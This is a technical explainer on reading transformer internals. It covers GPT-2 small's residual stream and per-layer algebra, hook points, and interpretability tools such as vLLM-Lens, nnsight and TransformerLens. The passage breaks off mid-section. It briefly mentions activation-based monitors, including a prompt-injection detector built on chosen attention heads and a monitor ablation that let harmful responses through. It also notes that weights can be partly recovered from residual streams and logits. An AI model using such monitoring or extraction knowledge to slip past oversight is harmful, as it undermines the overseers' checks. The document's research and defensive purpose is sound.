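# Residual-stream access versus component-level access in transformer interpretability

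## What is there to read inside a transformer layer?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most of today's large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. At every position, it then produces a score for each token that might come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain those scores from the computation behind them. To do this, they need to see intermediate values, and which ones they can see depends on the software they use to access the model. Some interfaces return one vector per token position at each boundary between layers. Others also return what each attention head, neuron and normalization step computed.

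That one vector is called the residual stream. Earlier work often called it the "embedding". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) uses "residual stream" instead, partly because layers add to the vector rather than replace it, and partly because the vector at one position often carries information about other tokens too.

The running example is GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by present standards, but interpretability researchers have studied it more often than almost any other model. Its residual stream is d = 768 numbers wide, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each (*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, 2026). Each head works with vectors 64 numbers wide (768 divided by 12), and each MLP has 3,072 neurons, four times the width of the stream. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and an input can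 be up to 1,024 tokens long.

### One token position, one layer

Before the first layer, the model looks up a 768-number vector for the token and adds a second vector that encodes its position. The sum is x_0. The residual stream entering layer l is x_l, with layers numbered 0 to 11.

The first thing layer l does is normalize. LayerNorm subtracts from x_l the mean of its 768 entries and divides by their standard deviation:

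normalized x = (x − mean) / scale, where scale = √( (1/d) Σ (x_k − mean)² )

The scale is a single number per position, and a tiny constant under the square root prevents division by zero. LayerNorm then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks out the right name in a sentence, prints the formula in its appendix without the 1/d, so numbers checked against it will be off by a constant factor of about 27.7. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean.

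Only the attention sublayer receives the normalized copy, and x_l itself stays unchanged. This arrangement is called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized after each addition, which rescaled the whole running total twice per layer. GPT-2 uses pre-norm, so the simple sums below hold.

Each of the 12 heads now multiplies the normalized vector by three matrices of its own and obtains a query, a key and a value, each 64 numbers long. To find out where to look, the head takes the dot product of the query at the current position i with the key at every position j up to and including i, divides by √64 = 8, and applies a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, written A(i, j). The head then averages the values with those weights and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O:

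r(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) v(j)

head output(i) = W_O r(i)

The result r is still 64 numbers long, while the head output is 768 long, the same length as the residual stream. Attention is the only stage in the layer where one position receives information from another.

Most code takes a shortcut here. It stacks the twelve r vectors end to end and multiplies the stack once by a large 768 × 768 matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, and observed that the single product equals the sum of twelve separate products:

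[W_O¹, W_O², …] · [r¹; r²; …] = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + …

The heads work independently, and their contributions add. But the ordinary forward pass doesn't compute the twelve head outputs as separate vectors, so a tool that reports them has to do extra arithmetic. The coordinates of the stacked r vectors don't correspond to the stream's coordinates, even though the stack has 12 × 64 = 768 entries, the same as the stream's width.

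The head outputs sum to a_l, the attention output. Adding it to x_l gives the midpoint, x_l + a_l. GPT-2 also adds one constant bias vector per attention sublayer. This vector belongs to no single head, and most written treatments leave it out.

A second normalization, with its own scale, prepares the midpoint for the MLP. A matrix maps the normalized vector to 3,072 numbers, one per neuron, and a nonlinear function called GeLU lets large positive numbers through almost unchanged while it squeezes negative ones towards zero. What comes out are the neuron activations s_1 to s_3072. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, each as wide as the stream. The dot product of the first with the MLP's input sets the activation, and the second, here written o_j, is what the neuron contributes when it is active. The MLP output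 is then a weighted sum:

m_l = Σ_j s_j o_j

plus, again, a constant bias. The output vectors o_j are parameters and stay the same for every text. Only the activations change. The whole layer comes down to one line:

**x_(l+1) = x_l + a_l + m_l**

After layer 11, the model applies a final normalization to x_12 and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix to get one logit for each of the 50,257 tokens. GPT-2 reuses its token embedding matrix for this step, as *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) mentions.

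Newer models change the components inside a layer, but each layer still adds an attention output and an MLP output to the stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) names Llama 3 as a model with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and with gated MLPs, which multiply each activation by the result of a second matrix product. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a mixture of experts. Most current models also encode position by rotating queries and keys inside attention, so their x_0 represents only the token.

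### Why researchers say that components "write"

Apply the layer equation twelve times and every intermediate x_l drops out:

x_12 = x_0 + a_0 + m_0 + a_1 + m_1 + … + a_11 + m_11

The last residual stream of GPT-2 small is the sum of 25 vectors: the combined token and position embedding, plus an attention output a_l and an MLP output m_l from each of the 12 layers. Splitting each a_l into heads and each m_l into neurons turns this into a sum of 144 head outputs, 36,864 scaled neuron vectors, the two embeddings and some constants. These vectors are all in the same 768-dimensional space, so a researcher can multiply any of them by the unembedding to see which tokens' logits it raises. This is the idea behind direct logit attribution.

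Components "write" to the stream by adding a vector to it, and "read" from it by multiplying it by a matrix (after normalization). The stream does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues liken it to a communication channel. What one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds the opposite. They found neurons whose output weights point almost directly against their input weights, and suspected that these neurons clear space for others. Space is limited, since 18,432 neurons have already added to a vector of 768 numbers by the time the stream enters layer 6 of GPT-2 small.

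Additivity holds only for the outputs, and each output depends nonlinearly on the stream through softmax, GeLU and the normalization scales. We can identify exactly which vector head 5 of layer 3 added, but the sum does not explain why the head added it. Subtracting that vector from x_12 does not give the x_12 of a model without the head, because every later layer would have received a different input and responded to it.

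The individual updates also can't be recovered from their sum alone. If one head adds (3, 1) and another adds (−2, 1), the stream changes by (1, 2), but countless other pairs of updates would produce the same change. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) builds this distinction into its formalism, in which every observation of the computation comes from either the stream's state or the component updates and their factors. A later section discusses how far the weights can help relate the two.

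States and updates also differ in what a single coordinate means. GeLU acts on each neuron separately, so "neuron 1,200" is a real unit of the computation, even if many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Coordinate 300 of the stream is not such a unit, because no operation singles it out. Leaving aside some details of normalization, one could rotate the whole 768-dimensional space, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and get the same model. Elhage and colleagues describe neurons as having a "privileged basis" and the stream as lacking one. Attention patterns also have a privileged basis, since their axes are token positions.

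The residual stream, which sums the components' outputs, can also be more stable across training runs than individual attention heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compared models trained from different random seeds. The heads varied considerably between runs, especially in the middle layers, while the residual stream was consistently more similar. The paper compared residual streams using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, which suits a vector with arbitrary axes. A finding about a particular head may therefore be specific to one training run even when a finding about the stream is not, although the evidence comes from models no larger than GPT-2 small.

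### The hook points

A hook point is a named place in the forward pass where an interface exposes a value. The table below follows one layer from top to bottom. Its short names and order of dimensions come from the documentation in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (TransformerLens, 2026). TransformerLens is an open-source library that puts hooks on nearly everything. The shapes are for a single text of n tokens.

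| Value | Short name | Shape in GPT-2 small | Residual-only interface? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering the layer, x_l | `resid_pre` | n × 768 | **Yes** |
| Normalization scale before attention | `scale` | n × 1 | No |
| Normalized attention input | `normalized` | n × 768 | No |
| Queries, keys, values | `q`, `k`, `v` | n × 12 × 64 each | No |
| Attention scores before softmax | `attn_scores` | 12 × n × n | No |
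| Attention pattern, A | `pattern` | 12 × n × n | No |
| Averaged values, r | `z` | n × 12 × 64 | No |
| Head outputs | `result` | n × 12 × 768 | No |
| Attention output, a_l | `attn_out` | n × 768 | No |
| Midpoint, x_l + a_l | `resid_mid` | n × 768 | No |
| Normalization scale before the MLP | `scale` | n × 1 | No |
| Neurons before GeLU | `pre` | n × 3,072 | No |
| Neuron activations, s | `post` | n × 3,072 | No |
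| MLP output, m_l | `mlp_out` | n × 768 | No |
| Residual stream leaving the layer, x_(l+1) | `resid_post` | n × 768 | **Yes** |

The last row of the table for one layer is the same vector as the first row for the next, so a residual-only interface to GPT-2 small offers 13 distinct vectors per position, x_0 to x_12. The table omits logits because they are the model's normal output, which an interface can return regardless of which hooks it has.

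The midpoint is also a state of the residual stream, and some tools offer it alongside the boundaries, but "residual-only" here excludes it. The exclusion matters because the boundaries alone give only the sum of a_l and m_l, and the midpoint is needed to separate them by subtraction.

For a text of 1,024 tokens, the residual stream at one layer boundary contains about 786,000 numbers, while the attention patterns of one layer contain about 12.6 million. Nearly half of the attention values are zero because positions cannot attend to later ones.

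Hook names and their documentation can mislead. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the guide to the library's newer interface, lists `attn.hook_out` once as the stream after attention and once as the attention output, which differ by x_l. It also gives the normalization scale a width of 768, where the older documentation has 1. vLLM, a program for running language models quickly, keeps the stream in two pieces, a "hidden state" and a "residual", so *VERS* (2026), a method for steering reasoning models, has to edit their sum to edit the stream. A hook that reads only one piece returns a vector of the right length that isn't the stream. The safest check is to fetch x_l, a_l, m_l and x_(l+1) for one sentence and see whether the first three add up to the fourth.

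### Reading, overwriting and holding the weights

The table records which values a user can read. People often confuse this with which values the user can overwrite while the model runs, or with whether the user has the model's weights.

Overwriting matters because recording a value doesn't show whether it affected the output. To find out, a researcher changes the value and runs the rest of the model. Elhage and colleagues did this in small attention-only models. They ran the model once and saved every attention pattern, then ran it again using the saved patterns. With the patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the tokens. In further runs they also replaced the head outputs, first with zeros and then with saved values, to measure how much chains of two or more heads contributed. Both steps need write access inside the layer. Overwriting x_l at a layer boundary is much less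 precise, since it changes the input to every later component.

Read and write access can be offered separately. *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for vLLM, uses one argument to return the residual stream and another to add steering vectors to it, so a provider could enable either one alone. A user with only read access can decompose activations and look for correlations but cannot intervene, while a user who can only add vectors can steer the model but cannot see the activations they are changing.

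Whether a user has the weights also matters. TransformerLens' *HookedTransformer* page notes that common implementations make weights fairly easy to extract and activations much harder. For someone who has the weights and a machine that can run them, this is an engineering problem. They can compute every row of the table, so a residual-only tool is merely inconvenient. For someone who reaches the model through a company's server, the same tool may limit what they can learn. They receive thirteen vectors per position, and without the unembedding they cannot turn even the last one into logits. A researcher with public weights and a file of saved residual streams falls between these two cases, able to recompute a good deal but unable to intervene without running the model.

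The usual labels for access do not settle any of this. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use "grey-box" to mean a limited view of internals, such as hidden activations or log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean logs, prompts and tool-call records, with no internals. "White-box" is more settled, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines it as full access to activations, weights and architecture, but an interface can grant these separately. Charnock and colleagues point to interfaces that would let outside evaluators use some white-box tools without receiving the parameters. A server that exposes only the residual stream in this way is grey-box by their definition, but falls between grey-box and white-box by the forensic paper's.

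## Why do some interfaces expose only the residual stream?

*vLLM-Lens* comes from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. It exposes only the residual stream, which users can read at chosen layers or add vectors to. Its developers list this restriction as an important drawback and refer users who need more access to nnsight or TransformerLens.

The plugin exposes only the residual stream partly because it was built for "top-down" methods, which look for information in a model, or alter that information, without a full account of how the model processes it. These methods include probes (small classifiers trained on activations), steering vectors, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). All of them can run on the residual stream alone.

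The vLLM-Lens plugin is also fast. Its developers generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, while saving one layer's residual stream for every token. On a single GPU, vLLM-Lens finished 8.1 times faster than the widely used Hugging Face Transformers library, 10.6 times faster than nnsight's vLLM version and 44.8 times faster than TransformerLens. It ran about 20% slower than vLLM did without extraction.

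These numbers mostly reflect differences between the underlying engines. Every tool saved the same residual stream, so the test doesn't show how fast the tools would be at reading heads or neurons. The developers also ran it on the cluster they had tuned their plugin for, and they did not test nnsight's remote service. A forthcoming version of nnsight matched vLLM-Lens on one GPU in a provisional run and was 1.9 times slower on four. But the developers expect the plugin's lead to grow in real audits, where different requests in one batch need different operations.

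The stronger argument for the plugin is that it can handle very large models. The developers ran three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on models of up to a trillion parameters. The run took 4 minutes 26 seconds for Kimi K2.5, the largest model, on four machines with four H100 GPUs each, and 5 minutes 43 seconds for the 745-billion-parameter GLM-5 on five such machines. They say that the other tools either didn't support models of this size, couldn't spread them over several machines or were far too slow.

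As of version 1.1.0, adding a hook point requires editing the plugin's source code, and the developers suggest in the documentation that a coding agent do this. They have announced a more flexible interface in the style of Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool for running researchers' code at chosen points in a model. Anyone planning around the residual-only limit can check the current release notes to see whether it still applies.

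### What each GPU holds

A model with hundreds of billions of parameters doesn't fit on one GPU. One remedy is tensor parallelism, which divides the matrices inside each layer among several GPUs that work on the same tokens. vLLM's source code for Llama models gives each GPU an equal share of the attention heads. The usual scheme also splits the MLP's neurons among the GPUs.

Suppose four GPUs ran GPT-2 small. (This would be pointless, but the numbers are easy.) In every layer, each GPU would hold 3 of the 12 heads and 768 of the 3,072 neurons. The first GPU computes the averaged values r for its three heads and multiplies them by the three matching blocks of the output matrix:

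p_1 = W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + W_O³ r³

This vector is already 768 numbers wide, but it contains the contributions of only three heads. The GPUs then exchange their partial sums and add them up, an operation known as an all-reduce. Afterwards every GPU holds the complete attention output:

a_l = p_1 + p_2 + p_3 + p_4

A second all-reduce completes the MLP output, so all four GPUs hold the same residual stream at each layer boundary, and vLLM-Lens reads it only from the first GPU. For steering, however, the plugin has to add the vector on every GPU, because each one continues from its own copy.

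To read heads or neurons, a tool must instead collect a piece from each GPU and put the pieces in order. In models where several heads share keys and values, there may be more GPUs than sets of keys and values. vLLM then stores the same set on several GPUs, and the tool has to discard the duplicates. None of this is very difficult, but someone has to write the code and update it as vLLM changes.

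Omitting a_l and the midpoint is a choice about scope, not a consequence of tensor parallelism. The first all-reduce leaves a_l complete on every GPU, so a plugin could read a_l or the midpoint from the first GPU as easily as it reads x_l.

### Other obstacles to hooks

vLLM gets much of its speed from optimizations that make any hook harder to add. It records a sequence of GPU operations once and replays it as a "CUDA graph", and an ordinary Python hook doesn't run during the replay. Turning the graphs off brings the hooks back but slows the model down. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Security Modules*, measured the cost on two 4-billion-parameter models. Their own monitoring system, which works with vLLM's optimizations on, kept at least 96% of normal throughput, while the integrations that other designs require kept between 17% and 85%.

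vLLM also packs tokens from many users' requests into one forward pass and rearranges the batch as requests finish. A hook sees the whole batch, so the tool has to work out which rows belong to whom. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues removed the part of their system that ties a monitor's state to the right request, it released 878 responses to harmful test prompts that the same policy otherwise refused. This applies to the residual stream as well, but each new kind of hook needs the same bookkeeping.

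Attention patterns pose a separate problem because fast implementations never store the full grid of attention weights. FlashAttention and similar GPU programs work through the keys in blocks and update a running weighted average of the values. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States* points out in a footnote that a tool cannot capture patterns from such a program without changing how the model computes attention.

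### How much data is there?

Another common reason to expose only the residual stream is data volume. The table below gives the figures for GPT-2 small at 2 bytes per number. The last column is for a 1,024-token text across all 12 layers.

| Value | Bytes per token and layer | Whole text, all layers | Where it is under tensor parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one boundary | 1,536 | 18.9 MB | Complete on every GPU |
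| Attention output, or midpoint | 1,536 | 18.9 MB | Complete on every GPU |
| Averaged values r, all heads stacked | 1,536 | 18.9 MB | Split by head |
| Queries and keys | 3,072 | 37.7 MB | Split by head |
| Neuron activations | 6,144 | 75.5 MB | Split by neuron |
| Separate head outputs | 18,432 | 226.5 MB | Not computed in the ordinary forward pass |
| Attention patterns, one full row per head | 24,576 | 302.0 MB | Not stored by fast attention programs |

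The stacked r vectors take up the same amount of space as the residual stream. Anyone with the weights can use them to compute the twelve separate head outputs, which together take up twelve times as much space, so storage size is no reason to leave out head access. Neuron activations take up four times as much space as the stream, which is inconvenient for large datasets but hardly matters for a single prompt.

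Attention patterns take up a lot of space, and they grow with context length. The sizes of the other quantities in the table depend only on the model's dimensions, but a row of attention weights has one entry for each position in the context. With the same twelve heads and a context of 131,072 tokens, a full row per head would take 3.1 MB for every token in every layer.

Even the residual stream alone can take up a lot of space in large models. In *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, Schmitt-Ulms calculates that the vectors for 8,000 tokens from just four layers of Qwen3-8B total 268 MB, too much to return in the body of a server's response. His post introduces vLLM's own extraction feature, which saves the vectors to a file instead.

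vLLM's hidden state extraction feature was built mainly for speculative decoding rather than interpretability. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes tokens and a large model checks them. Training a good draft model requires many of the large model's hidden states. Most vLLM users never need these vectors, so the developers wanted to avoid adding overhead in ordinary use. They reused the mechanism that already passed hidden states to draft models, which handles only states at layer boundaries. According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction* documentation, users can now save states for generated tokens as well as the prompt, and the last layer's vectors are taken before the final normalization.

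*DMI* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents a capture tool and suggests that a fast engine can expose much more than the residual stream. On Qwen3-4B, vLLM's extraction feature saves 37 vectors per token, one for each boundary of the model's 36 layers. DMI's hooks fire about 438 times per forward pass and return about 13 times as much data, including queries, keys, values, the stacked r vectors and the values around each MLP and normalization. The paper reports 15 to 17 times less extraction overhead than vLLM's feature at batch sizes of 16 to 32, but this is the developers' own benchmark of a research preview and covers only prompt processing.

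### Interfaces that reach inside layers

IBM's plugin for vLLM saves queries and keys instead of full attention patterns, which it recomputes when needed (see the later section on this method). In the table above, queries and keys take an eighth of the space of full patterns. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes the plugin's three built-in workers: one saves hidden states, one saves queries and keys, and one steers. Version 1 also builds its capture operations into the CUDA graphs by default, so users no longer have to give up vLLM's fast path.

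The plugin saves further space by capturing only what a task needs. Its configuration for detecting prompt injection, where a text contains instructions that compete with the user's, lists 41 heads of IBM's Granite 3.1 8B and specifies queries at the last token only. A monitor then measures how strongly those heads attend to the original instructions. This would be awkward with residual streams alone, because the monitor depends on particular heads. But the built-in workers don't capture neuron activations or head outputs, and the steering worker can only change the hidden states of whole layers.

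Research libraries expose more than the residual stream, but they are slower. TransformerLens originally reimplemented each supported model from scratch, which gave every model the same hook names. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) explains that this required adapting each new architecture by hand, and that the results could differ slightly from the original model's. nnsight instead wraps the original Hugging Face model and lets the user read or replace any module's input and output. Its weakness is that module names vary between models, so the layers are at `transformer.h` in GPT-2 but at `model.layers` in Llama.

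Dumas built nnterp on top of nnsight to give these parts common names across more than 50 model variants. To expose attention patterns, nnterp has to switch the model to a slower form of attention that stores them. It finds them by locating a variable inside Hugging Face's code, so the hook may break when that code changes. TransformerLens has since taken a similar approach with its newer interface, TransformerBridge, which also wraps a Hugging Face model and adds the library's hook names.

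| Interface | What it reads inside a layer | What it can overwrite |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM-Lens | Nothing | Adds vectors to the residual stream |
| vLLM's own extraction | Nothing | Nothing |
| vLLM Hook v1 | Queries and keys | Hidden states of whole layers |
| DMI | Queries, keys, values, stacked r, MLP and normalization inputs and outputs | Nothing yet |
| nnterp | Attention and MLP inputs and outputs; patterns in most models | The same values |
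| nnsight | Any module's input and output, and many variables in between | The same values |
| TransformerLens | Nearly everything | Nearly everything |

The vLLM Hook row covers the built-in workers only, since developers can write their own.

### Sending the code to the model

Running the analysis on the server that holds the activations avoids much of the data transfer. Suppose a researcher wants to know how much attention each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads pays to the first token, averaged over a text of 1,024 tokens. Downloading the attention patterns would transfer 302 MB. If the server computes the averages, it returns only 144 numbers, or 288 bytes.

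This is called remote execution, and nnsight supports it through the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that runs nnsight experiments on remote machines. The user writes code as if the model were on their own computer. nnsight records the requested operations and sends them to the server, which carries them out during the forward pass and returns only the values the user marked for saving. Interventions work the same way, so a researcher can replace one head's output and get back only the change in a logit. The vLLM-Lens developers found code written in this style hard to debug.

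The drawback is that the server must run instructions from outsiders. An operation that can read any value in the model could also copy the weights, so a host who wants to keep them secret must limit what the code may do and return. Even letting users choose a file path is risky, because they could write files anywhere on the server. vLLM's extraction feature therefore ignores user-chosen paths unless the operator allows them.

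A fixed set of hook points is much easier to secure than arbitrary user code. vLLM-Lens users send a list of layers, or vectors to add, and the server never runs their code.

### What a hook actually returns

Whichever interface a researcher picks, the name of a hook doesn't settle what it returns. vLLM's two-part residual stream shows how this goes wrong. vLLM's normalization function takes two vectors, adds them and returns two results: the normalized sum and the sum before normalization. A Llama layer uses it like this:

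1. The first normalization adds the two vectors from the previous layer, which gives x_l, and passes a normalized copy to attention.
2. Attention computes a_l.
3. The second normalization adds a_l to x_l, which gives the midpoint, and passes a normalized copy to the MLP.
4. The MLP computes m_l, and the layer returns the pair (m_l, x_l + a_l).

The first item, which the code calls `hidden_states`, is the MLP output, and the second, `residual`, is the midpoint. The stream leaving the layer, x_(l+1), is their sum, but vLLM leaves that addition to the next layer so that the GPU can add and normalize in one operation. A later version of vLLM returns the same pair.

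vLLM already separates the two halves of a layer update, but a tool that reports only the sum loses that separation. A hook that kept both m_l and the midpoint would let the user get a_l by subtracting x_l from the midpoint, without any extra computation inside the layer.

Code that reads a layer's output can easily pick up the wrong tensor. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) includes sample code for running its method on Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM. The code's hook keeps the first item the layer returns. In Hugging Face's library, that item was long the residual stream, but according to vLLM's source code, in vLLM it is only the MLP output. A classifier trained on residual streams would receive a vector missing most of the residual stream's content, and no error would be raised. The code is in an appendix on deployment, and the paper's results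 may not have come from it.

Hugging Face's own conventions have changed too. Dumas reports that from version 4.54 of its Transformers library, Llama and Qwen layers return a single array of activations instead of a tuple. Older code that took item 0 of the tuple now gets item 0 of the array, which is the first text in the batch. This silently broke many interpretability experiments. nnterp caught the change on the first day because it tests the shapes of a model's outputs each time it loads the model.

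In TransformerLens' documentation for TransformerBridge, `attn.hook_out` can mean either the attention output or the residual stream at the layer's midpoint. A researcher who wants the attention output may therefore get the midpoint and credit one layer's attention with everything that earlier layers wrote. The old name `hook_mlp_in` is also ambiguous. It refers both to the MLP's input, which is 768 numbers wide in GPT-2 small, and to the neurons before their nonlinearity, which are 3,072 wide, so a researcher can spot this mix-up from the shape.

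In the older library, the name `hook_result` returned twelve separate head outputs. The bridge documentation uses the same name for a single vector per position, as wide as the residual stream. If the software behaves as documented, a script that uses this name to read individual heads will get the sum of their outputs instead.

### Closed models

All these tools need an operator willing to install them on a server that has the weights. IBM notes that its plugin works only on open-weight models, which rules out those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The obstacle with closed models can't be purely technical, because providers already read activations for their own purposes. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues point to reports of providers running probes in production, where the probes need far less compute than a second model that screens the text.

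A company that sells access to a model has a commercial reason to keep even the residual stream private, since it would help a competitor copy the model. vLLM's documentation lists knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, among the uses for its saved hidden states. The stream can also reveal weights. In GPT-2 small, each logit is a linear function of the final stream, x_12, after normalization. A user who received x_12 and the full logits at about 768 sufficiently varied positions could therefore solve for the unembedding, merged with the final normalization's learned weights. Remote execution would reduce both risks, because a provider could let an outside evaluator run a probe and receive its score but not the vectors used to compute it.

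## What can be worked out from the residual stream alone?

Someone who has saved only residual streams can find out how much each layer changed the stream, but not which heads or neurons changed it. If they also have the model's weights, they can recompute everything inside a layer, as long as they have the stream at every position the layer reads from. Many practical cases fall between these two, and the simple subtraction that gives a layer's change in GPT-2 doesn't work for several recent model designs.

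### Subtracting one state from the next

Rearranging the layer equation gives the layer update:

**x_(l+1) − x_l = a_l + m_l**

A residual-only interface returns the vectors before and after each layer, so the user can subtract them to get the layer's update without needing the weights. In GPT-2 small, the 13 boundary vectors give 12 updates per token position. Subtraction also works across several layers. For example, x_9 − x_6 is the sum of everything that layers 6, 7 and 8 added.

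*Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) states the same identity for single sublayers, where the change in the stream across a sublayer equals that sublayer's output. To use it this way, the interface has to offer the midpoint:

a_l = midpoint − x_l

m_l = x_(l+1) − midpoint

In GPT-2, each result includes the sublayer's constant bias. Subtraction can't split either output any further.

To see why, suppose the user knows a_l exactly. Take any vector v that is 768 numbers wide, add it to the output of head 3 and subtract it from the output of head 7:

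(head 3 + v) + (head 7 − v) = head 3 + head 7

The attention output stays the same, and so do the midpoint, every later residual stream and the logits. If v points in a direction that raises the logit for "Paris", head 3 seems to promote "Paris" and head 7 to suppress it. Using −v instead swaps their roles. The residual stream is equally consistent with all these accounts. At each position, a_l gives 768 equations for the 9,216 unknown numbers in the twelve head outputs, which leaves 8,448 free. The MLP output does not uniquely determine the neuron activations either.

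Because a head's fixed weights must account for the updates on every text, observing more texts narrows down what each head could be outputting, but some ambiguity survives any amount of data. For example, GPT-2's value vectors include a learned bias. Since the attention weights sum to one, adding a constant vector b to one head's value bias shifts that head's output by W_O b at every position of every text. Subtracting W_O b from the bias shared by the whole attention sublayer cancels this shift. The new model then produces the same residual streams and logits as the old one on every input, even though one of its heads has a different output.

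A user could collect many pairs of residual-stream states from before and after a layer, x_l and x_(l+1), and train a copy of the layer on them. But a copy that predicts the layer's updates well may divide the computation among its heads differently from the original.

### Recomputing a layer from its input

A user who has the weights can rerun the layer. To recompute position i, they start from x_l at i and at every earlier position, then repeat the layer's steps to get the queries, keys, values, attention patterns and head outputs. Adding the head outputs and the attention bias to x_l gives the midpoint, from which the user can compute the neuron activations.

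Applying a layer's weights to the residual stream entering it repeats the model's own operations, so the user recovers the exact values. For example, the user can compute layer 9's attention patterns from only x_9, the residual stream entering that layer, and the layer's weights. This takes less than a twelfth of the computation of a full forward pass.

The user needs x_l at every earlier position, but researchers who train probes often save only the last token's vector. From that vector and the weights, the user can compute the last token's query, key and value. They can't compute its attention pattern, because the softmax normalizes scores across all the positions. They can't compute its neuron activations either, because those depend on the attention output. If the file also contains the last token's midpoint, the user can compute that token's neuron activations without the earlier positions.

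A user with the weights and the original text could also rerun the whole model from the first layer, so the saved streams only make the work faster. But they are needed when someone steered the original run by adding vectors to the stream, because rerunning the model on the text alone would leave out the steering. Recomputing from the saved x_l keeps the effect of the steering, provided the hook recorded x_l after the vector was added.

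### A test on the KV cache

In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recomputing keys and values from the residual stream. A model generating text normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. The paper claims that this cache is entirely redundant, because keys and values are fixed functions of the residual stream and the token's position.

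The researchers ran a 24-token prompt and saved the key-value cache and the residual stream entering each layer. They then recomputed the keys and values from the stream and compared them with the cached ones entry by entry. In five models with 135 million to 1.5 billion parameters, every key and value matched bit for bit. The models were SmolLM2-135M, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-0.6B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The match also held in every number format they tried.

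The sixth model, Gemma 3 4B, matched exactly at its five full-attention layers. Its other 29 layers use sliding-window attention, which limits how far back each token can attend. In those layers, the values matched but the keys did not. Qasim and colleagues explain that the cached keys encode a token's position within the window, whereas their recomputation used its position in the whole text. A user could supply the missing position index, but anyone who recomputes a layer has to copy such details exactly. Because of the mismatch, running Gemma without its cache cut its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, from 49.2% to 25.0%, which is about chance.

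In another experiment, the researchers ran SmolLM2-135M on "What language is spoken in France?" and replaced the entire residual stream at one layer with the stream from "What is the capital of Australia?". At each of the 30 layers, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same output probabilities as in the run on the Australian question. The same was true at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

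The architecture predicts these zeros, because the same weights processing the same vectors in the same order must give the same results. Qasim and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is implicit in the transformer's definition. Their experiments are most useful as a check that real implementations don't keep relevant state anywhere else. They directly compared only keys and values, not attention patterns, head outputs or neurons. But they also ran the five smaller models layer by layer without a cache and got identical scores on HellaSwag and a language-modelling test, which would be hard to explain if the layers' other components had produced different values.

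The paper didn't test any model that uses LayerNorm (as GPT-2 does), has mixture-of-experts layers, or has more than 4 billion parameters. LayerNorm shouldn't matter, since it is also a fixed function of the stream. All the runs used one library on one Apple computer, so exact agreement may not hold in other setups. A user who saves streams in vLLM and recomputes the layer in TransformerLens should expect small differences, because the two programs may add numbers in a different order. The other requests in a batch can also change the last bits of a result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes GPU programs written to prevent this.

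For Gemma 3 4B, the paper compares 136 KB per token for the full KV cache with 5 KB for a single residual vector. But recomputing layer 20's keys directly requires the stream that enters layer 20, and saving the stream at the entrance to all 34 layers would take 170 KB per token, more than the cache. A user who saves only one vector per token has to rerun the layers between that vector and the layer whose keys are needed. The paper reports that recomputing keys and values for 500 tokens took 0.2 to 0.3 times as long as reading them from memory, but these timings cover only the projection from a stream that is already available.

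Approximate weights are a poor substitute for the real ones. Qasim and colleagues replaced the key and value matrices of two small models with simplified versions that kept half of the 64 dimensions. The simplified matrices retained over 95% of the originals' "spectral energy", a measure of how much of a matrix an approximation captures, yet at most 15% of the generated tokens matched those of the original models. Errors in generated text build up from token to token, so one layer's head outputs might be less affected, but the result is still a reason to be wary of using training to copy a layer.

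In some newer models, the stream and the weights are not quite enough. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that the first three mixture-of-experts layers choose their experts by applying a fixed hash function to the token's ID. A user who has the stream but not the text can't tell which experts ran in those layers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing list of keys and values with a fixed-size memory that the model updates at every token. The user can rebuild that memory by replaying the updates from the first token onwards, but can't recover a softmax attention pattern, because these layers never compute one.

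### When the user has only the output projection

Suppose a user has the weights but saved the stream and the midpoint only for the last token. The user can get a_l by subtraction but can't recompute the heads, because the earlier positions are missing. The user might still be able to split a_l into heads using the output projection W_O. The same would apply if a provider published W_O but kept the other matrices secret.

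In GPT-2 small this works, at least on paper. The stacked r vectors are exactly as wide as the stream, so W_O is a square matrix:

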